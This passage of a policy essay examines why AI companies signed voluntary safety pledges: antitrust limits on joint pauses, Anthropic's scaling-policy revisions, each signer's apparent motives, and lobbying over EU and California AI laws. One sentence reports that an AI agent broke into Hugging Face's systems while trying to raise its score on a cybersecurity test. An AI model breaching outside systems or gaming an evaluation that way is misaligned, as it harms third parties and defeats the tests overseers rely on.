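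The Forum's members may have concluded that they needed something stronger. In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a separate body to set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, but its enforcement powers were still undefined (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

### Would an agreement to slow down be legal?

American competition law could have stopped the labs from promising each other to release models more slowly, even if they had wanted to. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Felstead explains that courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but treat a few kinds as illegal whatever the reasons. Agreements to limit output are among them, and a joint pause in building and selling AI models looks a lot like such an agreement.

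Even if a court weighed the benefits, it might not accept safety as a defence. A society of engineers once banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". AI labs could reply that their risks are far greater and fall on people who never bought the product, but Felstead doubts the labs' lawyers would want to test the argument. Plaintiffs who win such a case can collect three times their losses.

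Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that a lab should pause when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and that other labs should then pause work on similar models. Felstead thinks there is little legal risk if each lab decides for itself, and much more if they sign a contract. The risk is somewhere in between if each lab hires the same auditor. But the commitments, inspections and penalties that would make the labs likely to keep their word would also prove in court that they had an agreement.

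A pledge to a government avoids some of these difficulties. In July 2023 the companies made their promises to the White House, not to one another, and nothing in the text limited how many models they could release. They also signed together, so no company had to go first without knowing whether the others would follow. But the White House could not have protected them from antitrust law if they had agreed to slow down together. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum*, a 1940 case about oil companies, the Supreme Court held that officials' tacit approval of a price-fixing scheme did not make it legal.

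A law that required labs to stop at a certain level of danger would solve the competition law problem, because companies that obey a law are not colluding. This gave companies that feared a race a good reason to ask the government for one. Competition law may also help explain why the pledges covered testing in such detail but did not mention delay. It does not fully excuse the omission, since each company could have promised on its own to hold back a model that failed a test.

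Coordinating on safety did carry a legal risk. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day. Less than a week later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, arguing that the agreement was illegal and would make their subscriptions worth less (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to allow conversations about safety, but OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Senator Hawley, who had doubted in 2023 that an agency could resist the industry, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption.

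### Anthropic's race to the top

On 19 September 2023, two months after the White House signing, Anthropic made a separate commitment on its own by publishing its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarises it as a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptable. For example, if a model became capable enough to help make biological weapons, Anthropic would need stricter protection against misuse and theft. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that the company also promised to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time.

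Breaking the promise carried no legal penalty, but unlike the White House commitments, the promise linked a test result to a decision to stop. Anthropic hoped it would start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better safeguards. One company's policy would encourage others to publish their own, and the policies might become industry standards or the basis for laws. Anthropic (2026) set out this reasoning when it revised the policy. A lab that looked careless beside its rivals might lose customers, staff or goodwill, which would reduce the payoff of 4 for carelessness in the invented table.

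Anthropic thinks this partly worked. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months, some companies built comparable filters against questions about biological weapons, and California, New York and the EU later required developers to publish safety frameworks. But the British government had asked the leading companies for policies on the same subject in the autumn of 2023, so the companies might have written them anyway. Publishing a policy is also fairly easy, and it doesn't show that a company would give up a lead to follow it.

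Anthropic did accept some costs when it introduced its third level of safeguards in May 2025 for the models that needed it, and it later described the cost to the company as reasonable. That same month, it narrowed the level's security requirements so that they no longer included protection against sophisticated insiders. It said the dangers in question did not depend much on stolen models.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what other developers did. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic justified the change by saying that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the American government had turned against regulation, and that the highest levels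 of security were probably beyond any one company. It also argued that if careful developers stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might become less safe.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, makes the company's strongest promises depend on what its competitors do. These promises apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could do the work of all Anthropic's researchers or greatly speed up AI progress.

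| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | To delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| All its close competitors can make such a case | To match their safety or do better, and to delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
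| A close competitor is careless | No promise to delay |

The company's own list omits the last row, the situation that people worried about a race fear most. Since April 2026 the policy has made clear that Anthropic may pause in other cases too, and the July version says the company would "strongly consider" a pause to make its models safer, but the decision remains the company's. The policy resembles the successful strategy in Han's model, where developers act safely with partners who commit and take risks against those who refuse. But in that model someone punishes cheats, whereas Anthropic would have to judge its rivals from whatever evidence it could find.

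A sceptic can say of this revision that Anthropic promised to pause when its models were far from dangerous, took the credit, and withdrew the promise before it became hard to keep. Anthropic maintains that it had not yet faced a choice between pausing and falling behind careless rivals, but thought that choice likely enough to prepare for. Either way, its promise to pause regardless of what rivals did lasted less than two and a half years, which is a reason to doubt that the vaguer pledges of July 2023 could have restrained any company in a close race.

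The change is also what one would expect from a company that wants to slow down only if others do. Felstead reports that in June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. But a company that never intended to pause could safely say this too, as long as nobody could verify a pause. Some employees shared the wish. In July more than 1,200 of them at leading labs asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

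A lab can pause alone despite competition, at least for a short time. OpenAI paused training in 2026 after an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the breach had shaken Altman, who then said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". No pledge had required OpenAI to pause, and its rivals had not agreed to join it.

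## Why did companies with different businesses sign the same pledge?

Fear of losing a race can explain why a company signed the pledge only if that company was in the race. Of the seven companies at the White House in July 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic made their money by selling access to their own models. Meta sold advertisements, Amazon sold goods and rented out computers, and Inflection had barely begun to sell anything. The White House text named five existing products as examples of the frontier, all made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon.

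Companies with such different businesses could sign the same pledge partly because it left out most of what would have hurt them. Carrier Management (2023) pointed out that it did not address jobs, market competition, copyright or the environmental effects of building models. Amba Kak, the head of the AI Now Institute, told its reporters that a wider public debate would raise issues that companies "almost certainly won't voluntarily commit to", because some of those issues would affect how the companies made money. Even on safety, the signers had to report risks but not eliminate them, according to TTNews' *Amazon, Six Other Companies Commit to AI Safeguards*. Meta would probably not have signed a pledge that banned releasing model weights.

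### Meta and the release of Llama 2

On 18 July, three days before the signing, Meta released Llama 2 and let businesses use it for free. Microsoft and Amazon planned to offer the model to their cloud customers, according to Axios' *Meta's double-headed Llama* (2023).

Meta could afford to give Llama 2 away because it did not sell models. Advertising brought in $31.5 billion of its $32 billion revenue that quarter, according to Meta's *Second Quarter 2023 Results Conference Call* (2023). On that call, five days after the signing, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that openness would let outsiders find security flaws and make the model cheaper to run, which mattered to a company planning at least $27 billion of capital spending that year. He also said that good engineers would want to work at the company that built the tools everyone used. The largest cloud companies would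 have to pay Meta if they resold Llama 2, though Zuckerberg did not expect much money from this soon.

The third White House pledge, to guard "unreleased" model weights, did not conflict with Meta's strategy of publishing its weights. Suppose Meta trained a model more powerful than GPT-4 and spent five months testing it. During those months it would have to limit which employees could reach the weights, watch for disloyal insiders and store the weights securely. The duty would end when Meta published them, because they would no longer be unreleased. The pledge thus guards against theft while leaving each company to decide whether to release its weights.

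Meta had reason to want unreleased weights protected, because when the first LLaMA leaked in March, the company lost control over who had the model's weights. Its plan to charge cloud companies also depended on owning the weights, so it gave up nothing by agreeing to treat unreleased weights as "core intellectual property".

Meta's policy for the British government that autumn applied this promise only to unreleased weights "for frontier AI systems as defined in the White House Commitments". Llama 2 was already public, and Meta did not consider it a frontier model. Meta also told the government that it had "a variety of insider threat detection programs", but Wang and colleagues gave it no credit for protecting weights, perhaps because they wanted evidence about Meta's flagship model, whose weights anyone could download.

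In the week Meta released Llama 2, Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, played down what the model could do. He told Axios that it did not belong with the "frontier models" and that Meta was not trying to build artificial general intelligence. He said tests of whether it would help with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons had found only "very marginal" problems. On the BBC he called such models "quite stupid" and said that many warnings of existential threats were about models that did not exist yet, as Taylor (2023) reported in Fortune. He had an obvious interest in saying this just after the release.

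But Clegg acknowledged that some models had to stay closed for safety. In an article for the Financial Times, he wrote that more advanced AI, if it became plausible, "may necessitate a different response", according to National Technology News' *Openness around AI is ‘the way forward’*. Someone with these views could sign the pledges sincerely, since the promises about particular models applied only to future ones. It is harder to believe that Meta signed out of fear of a catastrophe, because by the time of the UK summit Clegg was comparing public fears of AI to a "moral panic" and warning against premature calls for regulation, as Hogg (2023) reported in Fortune.

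Meta said at least four times in the British document that it joined because the pledges represented "an emerging industry-wide consensus" about things it had been building into its products for years. This is about as close as any signer came to admitting that it signed because the others did, although Meta was also claiming that the others now agreed with its existing practices.

Meta most likely signed because doing so required little of it, and because refusing in the week of Llama 2's release would have made open models look reckless. Meta's statement supports the first reason fairly well, but the second rests on timing, which could be a coincidence. Zuckerberg's opening remarks to investors on 26 July covered Llama 2 at some length but did not mention the pledges, so Meta evidently did not think they mattered much to its shareholders.

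### Amazon and its cloud customers

Amazon developed its own models, called Titan, but also sold access to other companies' models through its cloud business, Amazon Web Services. The pledges would restrict Amazon as a developer only if it built a model more powerful than GPT-4. They did not require cloud companies to test models they hosted for others, so Amazon could offer Llama 2 without testing it first.

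Amazon's statement on the signing is some of the plainest evidence that a signer used the pledges to sell products. In it, Amazon called itself one of the leading "developers and deployers" of AI and described the pledges as "aligned with" what it already did. Much of the rest is about its products. Amazon called CodeWhisperer, its programming assistant, "the only AI coding companion with built-in security scanning". It also recommended its tool for finding bias in models and its service cards, which describe for customers what an AI service is for and where it falls short.

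Promoting products in the announcement doesn't show that Amazon signed for marketing reasons, since a large company's press office would probably have added them anyway. But Amazon also had a competitive reason to take part. The heads of Microsoft and Google, its two main rivals in cloud computing, had attended the White House meeting in May, and Amazon's had not. If Microsoft and Google had signed in July without Amazon, their sales staff could have mentioned it to cautious customers such as banks and hospitals.

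Amazon may also have wanted governments to adopt compatible rules. Its general counsel, David Zapolsky, later called for guardrails that would "ensure global interoperability", according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Calls for Development of Global Rules for Responsible AI*. Compatible rules would help any company selling the same cloud services in dozens of countries. Amazon's main motive seems to have been keeping the trust of its cloud customers, but the evidence for this is mostly its own advertising.

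### Microsoft and Google

Microsoft and Google had both kinds of business. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, sold OpenAI's models through its cloud and was Meta's preferred partner for Llama 2. Google built its own models, put AI into Search, Maps and Translate, and also rented out computers. By signing, each could expect to improve its standing with customers, as Amazon could, and to influence future rules, as OpenAI could.

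Microsoft and Google had similar businesses, but Microsoft asked for licensing and a new agency while Google preferred existing regulators. A company's business therefore does not determine what regulation it supports. At the signing, Microsoft's Brad Smith also backed a national registry of high-risk systems, while Google's Kent Walker said Google designed its AI to be "responsible from the start", according to TTNews.

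### What Inflection wanted, and what became of its pledge

Inflection was the youngest and smallest of the seven. It had launched its chatbot, Pi, only that spring, though it had just raised $1.3 billion from investors that included Microsoft and Nvidia. It wanted to be seen as a leading laboratory, and the White House listed it with six far better-known companies. Inflection AI's *The precautionary principle* announced that the company was "partnering with other major AI labs" and named all six, which helped Inflection, then about a year old, present itself as a major lab too.

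Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, told reporters after the ceremony, "This is super competitive and we wouldn't come together under other circumstances." According to VentureBeat, he called the announcement a "small but positive first step". Inflection complained that AI safety had been confined to meetings, journals and "breathless op-eds". These remarks are consistent with Inflection wanting its rivals to accept the same restraints.

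In an interview with the Financial Times published on 1 September, Suleyman said the United States should require everyone who used Nvidia's chips to agree to at least the voluntary commitments. Fortune (2023) reported that he saw the chips as a "chokepoint" through which the government could reach every serious developer.

Suleyman's proposal counts against the idea that Inflection signed to head off a law, because he was asking for one. It is less clear whether he wanted to restrain a race or to burden competitors. Inflection had already signed, so the rule would have added nothing to its obligations, while a later start-up would have had to accept the pledges before it could buy chips. But the pledges were loosely worded and easy to meet, so they would have done little to keep competitors out. The company's statements are good evidence that it wanted both to restrain rivals and to gain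 status, but they don't show which mattered more.

In March 2024 Suleyman and most of the staff moved to Microsoft, which reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, largely to license its models. Under a new chief executive, Sean White, Inflection turned to selling AI to businesses and largely gave up trying to build the most powerful models. The July 2023 promises about models covered only those beyond the frontier, so they probably no longer applied to anything Inflection was building.

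Nobody withdrew the pledge, and Inflection stayed on the list. Despite its low overall score, it was one of only two companies, with Google, that Wang and colleagues credited with empowering their trust and safety teams. Suleyman now worked for another company that had signed the same pledge. The status that Inflection gained in July 2023 had lasted about eight months, and the episode shows that a company's promise may mean little once the people who made it have left.

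### Why would a company without a frontier model sign?

The eight companies that joined in September 2023 had less in common than the first seven. Cohere built language models for businesses, and Stability AI gave away image generators. Adobe put image generation into its design software. IBM and Salesforce sold software to large organisations, and Palantir sold data analysis to armies and companies. Scale AI prepared training data, and Nvidia made the chips that nearly everyone else depended on.

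The pledges required more of some companies than of others. The September text defined each signer's duties relative to its own best model, so Cohere took on duties for its next major model, while a company with no general-purpose model of its own took on very few. The White House also added a sentence recognising that AI companies "have different responsibilities depending on their roles". That suited businesses that built on other people's models, and it resembled IBM's argument in May for regulating uses of AI. Wang and colleagues thought some of the promises, especially the one on protecting model weights, were inappropriate for companies that mostly did not develop models.

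Pressure to conform is one explanation. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that signing does a company 2 units of harm, and that staying off the list does it 0.4 units for each prominent company already on it. The company won't sign an empty list, but it will sign one with seven names, because staying off would then do it 2.8 units of harm, even though the pledge is no more useful to it than before. For this to happen, others must have a different reason to sign first, or a government must bring several companies in together, as happened in July.

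Conformity should therefore explain the later signers better than the first ones. Companies that sign only to avoid standing out should also do little to fulfill the pledge. Wang and colleagues' scores fit this, since the September group did much worse than the July group. But the September companies also had fewer frontier models to test and report on, which would lower their scores whatever their motives.

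The promise to reward people for reporting flaws is a better test, because a software company can run such a programme without having trained a frontier model. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 75% on it, and the scores for all sixteen companies imply that the other ten averaged about 10%. Some of the ten may have had bounty programmes that did not clearly cover AI, but such a low average on a fairly easy promise suggests that several signed without planning to change much.

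Staying out must have done little harm to some companies. Elon Musk's xAI, which he announced the same month as the first signing, never signed and still became one of the leading developers. Musk cared less than most executives about pleasing the Biden administration. A company that sold to federal agencies or to nervous corporate customers would have risked more by not signing.

Government contracts may have mattered to some of the September group. Palantir and Scale AI worked for the American military, and IBM, Salesforce, Adobe and Nvidia also had government customers. The White House (2023) said in its 12 September announcement that it would soon publish draft guidance on how federal agencies should develop, buy and use AI. A supplier could reasonably have wanted to be on the list before officials wrote that guidance. But the announcement offered signers no preference in contracts, and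 there is no direct evidence that any company signed for this reason.

A few companies had more specific reasons to sign. Adobe had helped found the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which sets a technical standard for recording where an image came from, and the fifth pledge encouraged companies to adopt tools of that kind. The pledges therefore promoted a standard Adobe had been trying to spread for years. Stability AI, which had already argued for open models in a paper to the Senate, could show by signing that an open developer could make the same promises as a closed one. These readings rest on the companies' known interests, not on anything they said about signing.

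Nvidia wanted to look cooperative while American lawmakers considered what to restrict. The US government had restricted exports of its best chips to China since 2022, and Suleyman had just proposed using its chips to control the whole industry. Nvidia announced its signature together with the Senate testimony of its chief scientist, Bill Dally, who told senators that they should balance safety against encouraging innovation.

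Nvidia and IBM signed in September but not in July. Emily Bender explained their absence in July by telling Tech Brew that they were not "playing that game so much", meaning the talk of AI that might escape human control. However, the September text they signed still mentioned models copying themselves. They may not have been invited in July, since, as Quartz noted, it was unclear how the White House had chosen the first seven companies.

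Apple signed in July 2024, a year after the first group. According to Wang and colleagues, it had by then launched Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its phones and computers. Few people would have expected Apple on a list of generative AI companies before the launch, but afterwards its absence would have been noticeable because nearly all of its large American competitors had already signed.

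Apple's behaviour also fits the idea that companies signed to conform. Among the companies with audio or image models, only Apple got no credit for marking AI-generated content. It was also the only one of the sixteen companies that did not say which uses its models were unsuitable for. But Apple had only five months to act before the researchers stopped counting, so it may have been slow rather than indifferent.

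### Why did only four of the seven found the Frontier Model Forum?

Meta, Amazon and Inflection promised on 21 July to "establish or join a forum" for sharing information on safety. Five days later, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum without them. None of the three seems to have publicly explained its absence.

The Forum's founders were the same four companies whose heads had met Vice President Harris in May. They had been discussing frontier risks with the White House, and perhaps with each other, for longer than the other three companies. They also had business ties. DailyAI's *Microsoft, Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI launch the Frontier Model Forum* (2023) observed that Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and Google in Anthropic. Four companies that already knew each other could set up an organisation faster than seven. Amazon announced an investment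 in Anthropic that September, before it joined the Forum, but that may be a coincidence.

The rules for joining probably mattered as well. In the founding announcement, Anthropic (2023) and its partners welcomed other organisations that developed and deployed frontier models. About a week earlier, Clegg had said that Llama 2 was not a frontier model, so Meta could hardly have used it to qualify without contradicting him. Meta also had little reason to help a group define good practice when one of its members, OpenAI, doubted that releasing powerful models openly was wise.

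In December 2023 Meta and IBM launched a separate body, the AI Alliance, to promote open development. Its founding members included universities, the Linux Foundation and the physics laboratory CERN. The Guardian's *Meta and IBM launch ‘AI Alliance’ to promote open-source AI development* described an open camp and a closed camp that disagreed about safety and about who should profit from AI. Fortune (2023) noted that the Alliance had not yet defined "open", and asked whether Meta might bend the word to suit large companies. Meta seems to have wanted to help write the definitions, as the Forum's founders did, but in an organisation that started from openness.

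Meta and Amazon joined the Forum in May 2024. By then Zuckerberg had said that Meta was trying to build general intelligence after all. The membership condition had also become easier to meet. The Forum required new members to show that they were "actively building toward or deploying" frontier models, so Amazon could qualify through the models it hosted. Clegg said that membership would let Meta continue its work on a "safer and open AI ecosystem". Inflection never joined, and by May 2024 it had lost most of its staff.

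### The sixteen signatories compared

| Company | Main business in mid-2023 | Position on licensing in 2023 | Likeliest motive for signing | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Selling access to its own models | In favour, above a threshold of capability | Influence over future rules, goodwill with officials | Moderate |
| Anthropic | Selling access to its own models | Wanted compulsory safety tests before release | Getting rivals to accept similar standards | Moderate |
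| Microsoft | Software and cloud services, including OpenAI's models | In favour, for models and data centres | Clear rules and the trust of customers | Moderate |
| Google | Advertising, cloud services and its own models | Preferred existing regulators | Goodwill and influence over standards | Weak |
| Meta | Advertising, while giving its models away | Warned against regulating too early | Low cost, conformity and protecting open release | Moderate |
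| Amazon | Retail and cloud services, including other companies' models | No clear position | The trust of cloud customers | Weak to moderate |
| Inflection | A consumer chatbot | Wanted to make the pledges compulsory for users of Nvidia's chips | Status, and restraining larger rivals | Moderate |
| IBM | Software and services for businesses | Against regulating the technology itself, open to licences for some tools | The trust of business customers | Moderate |
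| Nvidia | AI chips | No clear position | Goodwill with a government that could restrict its sales | Weak |
| Adobe | Design software | No clear position | Promoting its standard for marking content | Weak |
| Cohere and Stability AI | Their own smaller models | No shared position | Recognition beside larger developers | Weak |
| Palantir, Salesforce and Scale AI | Software and data services for companies and governments | No shared position | Government contracts, customers and conformity | Weak |
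| Apple (2024) | Phones and computers | No clear position | Conformity, once it had an AI product | Weak |

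## Did the companies support binding rules when lawmakers wrote them?

The companies risked little by supporting licensing in 2023, because Congress never came close to voting on it. Lawmakers in Brussels and California did write binding rules for AI developers, and the companies had to decide whether to support those rules, oppose them or ask for changes.

### OpenAI, Google and Microsoft in Brussels

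The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, published in 2021, classified AI systems by use. A system that screened job applicants or graded exams counted as "high risk", so its provider would have strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. General-purpose models did not fit this scheme well, because the same model could screen applicants for one customer and write advertisements for another. In 2022 European lawmakers considered wording that would have put many of these models in the high-risk class.

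OpenAI lobbied the EU to weaken its AI Act. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, drew on European Commission records obtained through freedom of information requests. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022 and raised concerns that more AI systems would be classed as high risk by default. An official who knew about the meeting told Perrigo that OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

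OpenAI gave its views that September in a seven-page white paper, two months before it released ChatGPT. It wrote that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system "by itself", though customers might use it in high-risk ways. It asked for several changes:

- Lawmakers should drop an amendment that made a system high risk if people could mistake its text or images for authentic human work. OpenAI thought the Act's labelling rules were enough.
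- Minor uses in schools and workplaces should not count as high risk, such as drafting job descriptions or writing exam questions for a person to check.
- Developers should be able to update a model quickly for safety reasons, without first going through a long official assessment.

The last request would have helped the public as well as OpenAI, because it would have let developers repair dangerous flaws without waiting. The first would mainly have spared OpenAI work. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for lighter duties on developers of general-purpose models. They wanted the strictest requirements to fall on companies that deliberately applied AI to a high-risk use. Many of those companies would have been smaller than Google and would have known less about how the models worked.

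The text that the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 gave OpenAI much of what it had asked for. It no longer suggested that general-purpose systems were inherently high risk, and the amendment about authentic-looking content was gone. Developers of foundation models instead got a shorter list of duties, including assessing risks, preventing illegal content and disclosing whether they had trained on copyrighted material. OpenAI told Perrigo that it supported this separate category. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, said of the company, "They got what they asked for." But Google and Microsoft had asked for similar things, so it is hard to tell how much OpenAI's lobbying achieved.

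In May 2023, the month of his Senate testimony, Altman told reporters in London that he had "a lot" of criticisms of the Act and that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply. He soon withdrew the warning and said the company had no plans to leave. OpenAI replied to Perrigo that European policymakers had asked for its comments in 2022, that the Act had "evolved substantially" since then, and that the company supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

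Altman's licensing proposal was consistent with the white paper. In both Washington and Brussels, OpenAI wanted the strictest rules to exempt the models it was already selling. Someone could sincerely have held both positions if they thought GPT-3 was fairly harmless but its distant successors would be dangerous.

OpenAI's conduct is harder to reconcile with a general wish for regulation. Altman talked about leaving the EU market over the AI Act, the strict law closest to passing. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, complained that OpenAI boasted of its safety measures but refused when anyone proposed making them the legal minimum. If OpenAI had mainly wanted governments to write its existing practices into law, it should have welcomed such proposals.

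### What do the American lobbying reports for 2023 show?

OpenAI reported spending about $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023, the year of Altman's testimony, according to OpenSecrets, a non-profit that tracks money in politics. Meta spent about $19 million. OpenSecrets counted more than 450 organisations that lobbied the federal government on AI that year, nearly three times as many as in 2022.

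These figures are weak evidence of the companies' motives. American law requires companies to report how much they spend on lobbying and which subjects and bills they discuss, but not which side they take, so a company that asked for licensing and one that fought it could have filed nearly identical reports. The totals also cover all of a company's lobbying, and Meta lobbied on many issues besides AI. OpenAI's small budget suggests that in 2023 it relied mostly on Altman's access to officials. It spent about $1.76 million in 2024, when legislators had begun to write bills that would bind it.

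### SB 1047 and its opponents

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. It applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train, so, like most 2023 definitions, it covered no model known to be on sale. The bill would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and report safety incidents. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose carelessness led to a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage.

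SB 1047 did not require a licence, so a developer could have released a model without government approval. In that respect, the bill was milder than the plan Altman had given Senator Kennedy. The companies that signed the White House commitments had already promised much of what the bill would have made compulsory, including outside testing.

OpenAI opposed the bill anyway. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that Congress should deal with frontier models, because they raised questions of national security, and that the bill might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener answered that Kwon had not criticised a single provision, and that the bill applied to every company doing business in California, wherever it was based. Two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, reminded legislators of Altman's calls for regulation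 and wrote that "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it".

Kwon's preference for federal law has some merit, since fifty different state laws on frontier models would be hard to follow. But OpenAI did not apply it consistently. In the same month, it supported another California bill, AB 3211, which would have required companies to mark AI-generated content. Microsoft and Adobe backed it too. All three companies were already marking content, and a requirement to do so carried much less legal risk than liability for a catastrophe.

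Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047. Meta's main objection was that developers of open-weight models might be held responsible for what others did with a model after downloading it. This objection addressed what the bill would do, and it also fit Meta's business, since Meta released open-weight models.

Anthropic changed its position during the debate. In July 2024 it said it would support the bill only if legislators amended it. It wanted to remove a planned state office for frontier models and to limit the state's power to punish a developer before any harm had happened. Under its proposal, a court would instead consider the quality of a developer's safety plan after a disaster. Legislators accepted some of these changes in August. Amodei then wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the new version's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he said Anthropic was not certain of this.

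Anthropic's amendments made SB 1047 weaker at preventing harm, and its endorsement of the amended bill could be called lukewarm. But Anthropic went beyond asking for changes and told the governor in public that the bill was probably worth having, while OpenAI opposed the amended bill. Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, also supported SB 1047, although his company had never signed the White House pledges. Three of the original signers opposed the bill, so signing a pledge was a poor guide to who would accept binding rules.

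Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He argued that it would give the public a false sense of security by regulating only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

### OpenAI asks for voluntary rules in 2025

Kwon's letter implied that OpenAI would welcome binding federal rules. But when the new Trump administration invited proposals for its AI policy in March 2025, OpenAI asked it to override state AI laws and replace them with a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government, according to *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules* (Meyer, 2025).

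Under this plan, a company would deal with a single federal office, a "front door" to the government's security and economic experts. The government would encourage companies to join by making it easier for them to win federal contracts. Companies that joined would be exempt from what OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called "overly burdensome" state laws. Lehane argued that China would benefit if American companies had to follow such laws and Chinese companies did not. The concern about conflicting rules was reasonable, since state legislators had 741 AI bills pending at the time, by one think tank's count.

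This proposal is the clearest case of a company offering voluntary measures in place of binding ones. Companies would accept a voluntary scheme, and the federal government would pre-empt state laws. A company that objected to SB 1047 only because it came from a state would have asked for a binding federal version.

Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025. *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* (Goldman, 2025) described the hearing as "worlds away" from his first one. He asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", and spent much of his time on the need for chips, energy and data centres. The Washington Post reported that he called it "disastrous" to require government approval before companies released powerful AI, although he had recommended almost exactly that requirement two years earlier.

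Some of the change came from the setting, because the senators had called the hearing to discuss competition with China, whereas in 2023 they had asked about safety. OpenAI had also changed. Goldman noted that half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI, including Ilya Sutskever, had left by the summer of 2024, and that nearly a fifth of the company now worked in sales. Lehane had joined only in 2024. But Altman was still in charge, and in his 2023 testimony he had also worried about China overtaking America and still supported the idea of a licence.

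### Federal pre-emption and election money

A few weeks later, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to keep the ban. This was very different from Microsoft's position in 2023, when it asked for licences and a new agency, because the ban would have removed the existing state rules without putting federal rules in their place.

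Amodei opposed the ban in the New York Times, calling it "far too blunt an instrument". He wanted Congress to require frontier developers to publish their safety policies and test results, and thought that this national standard could then replace state laws on the subject. Like Lehane, he preferred one national rule to many state ones, but in 2025 he wanted Congress to pass that rule before blocking state laws. Senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

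Supporters of federal pre-emption then turned to elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the founders of Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. OpenAI itself did not donate. Meta set up its own committees to support state candidates friendly to the industry. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

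These donations are better evidence than speeches because they cost money and help some politicians defeat others. They also show that the industry no longer had a common position, if it ever had one. But Brockman's money is better evidence of his own preferences than of OpenAI's, and Anthropic may have expected its gift to please customers and recruits who cared about safety.

### SB 53 and the European code

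Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which mostly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September, three weeks before Newsom signed it.

OpenAI had written to Newsom in August. Its letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), did not mention SB 53 by name or ask for a veto. It recommended that California treat a developer as complying with state rules if the developer had signed a similar framework elsewhere or had a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI already had such an agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for national security risks. OpenAI had also just announced that it would sign the EU's code of practice, which explains how developers can meet the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose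 models.

This would have made it easy for OpenAI to comply with California's law, because it had already taken the steps that would count as compliance. It would also have left California with little to enforce, since a federal testing agreement was voluntary and a company could presumably end it. Under Lehane's wording, signing would have been enough, whether or not the developer then kept its side of the agreement.

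The letter also contained a better argument, that federal experts could test models using classified information about weapons, which no state could do. Lehane wanted California to exempt small developers from requirements "that larger companies are in a better position to bear", and the final law exempts most of them through its revenue threshold.

All the main companies had to respond to the same EU code, so their positions can be compared. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it in the summer of 2025. Meta refused, and its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Refusing did not free Meta from any duty under the Act. The companies that signed chose the easiest way to comply with an existing law, so their signatures do not show that they wanted it.

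### Why did OpenAI ask for mandatory rules in 2026?

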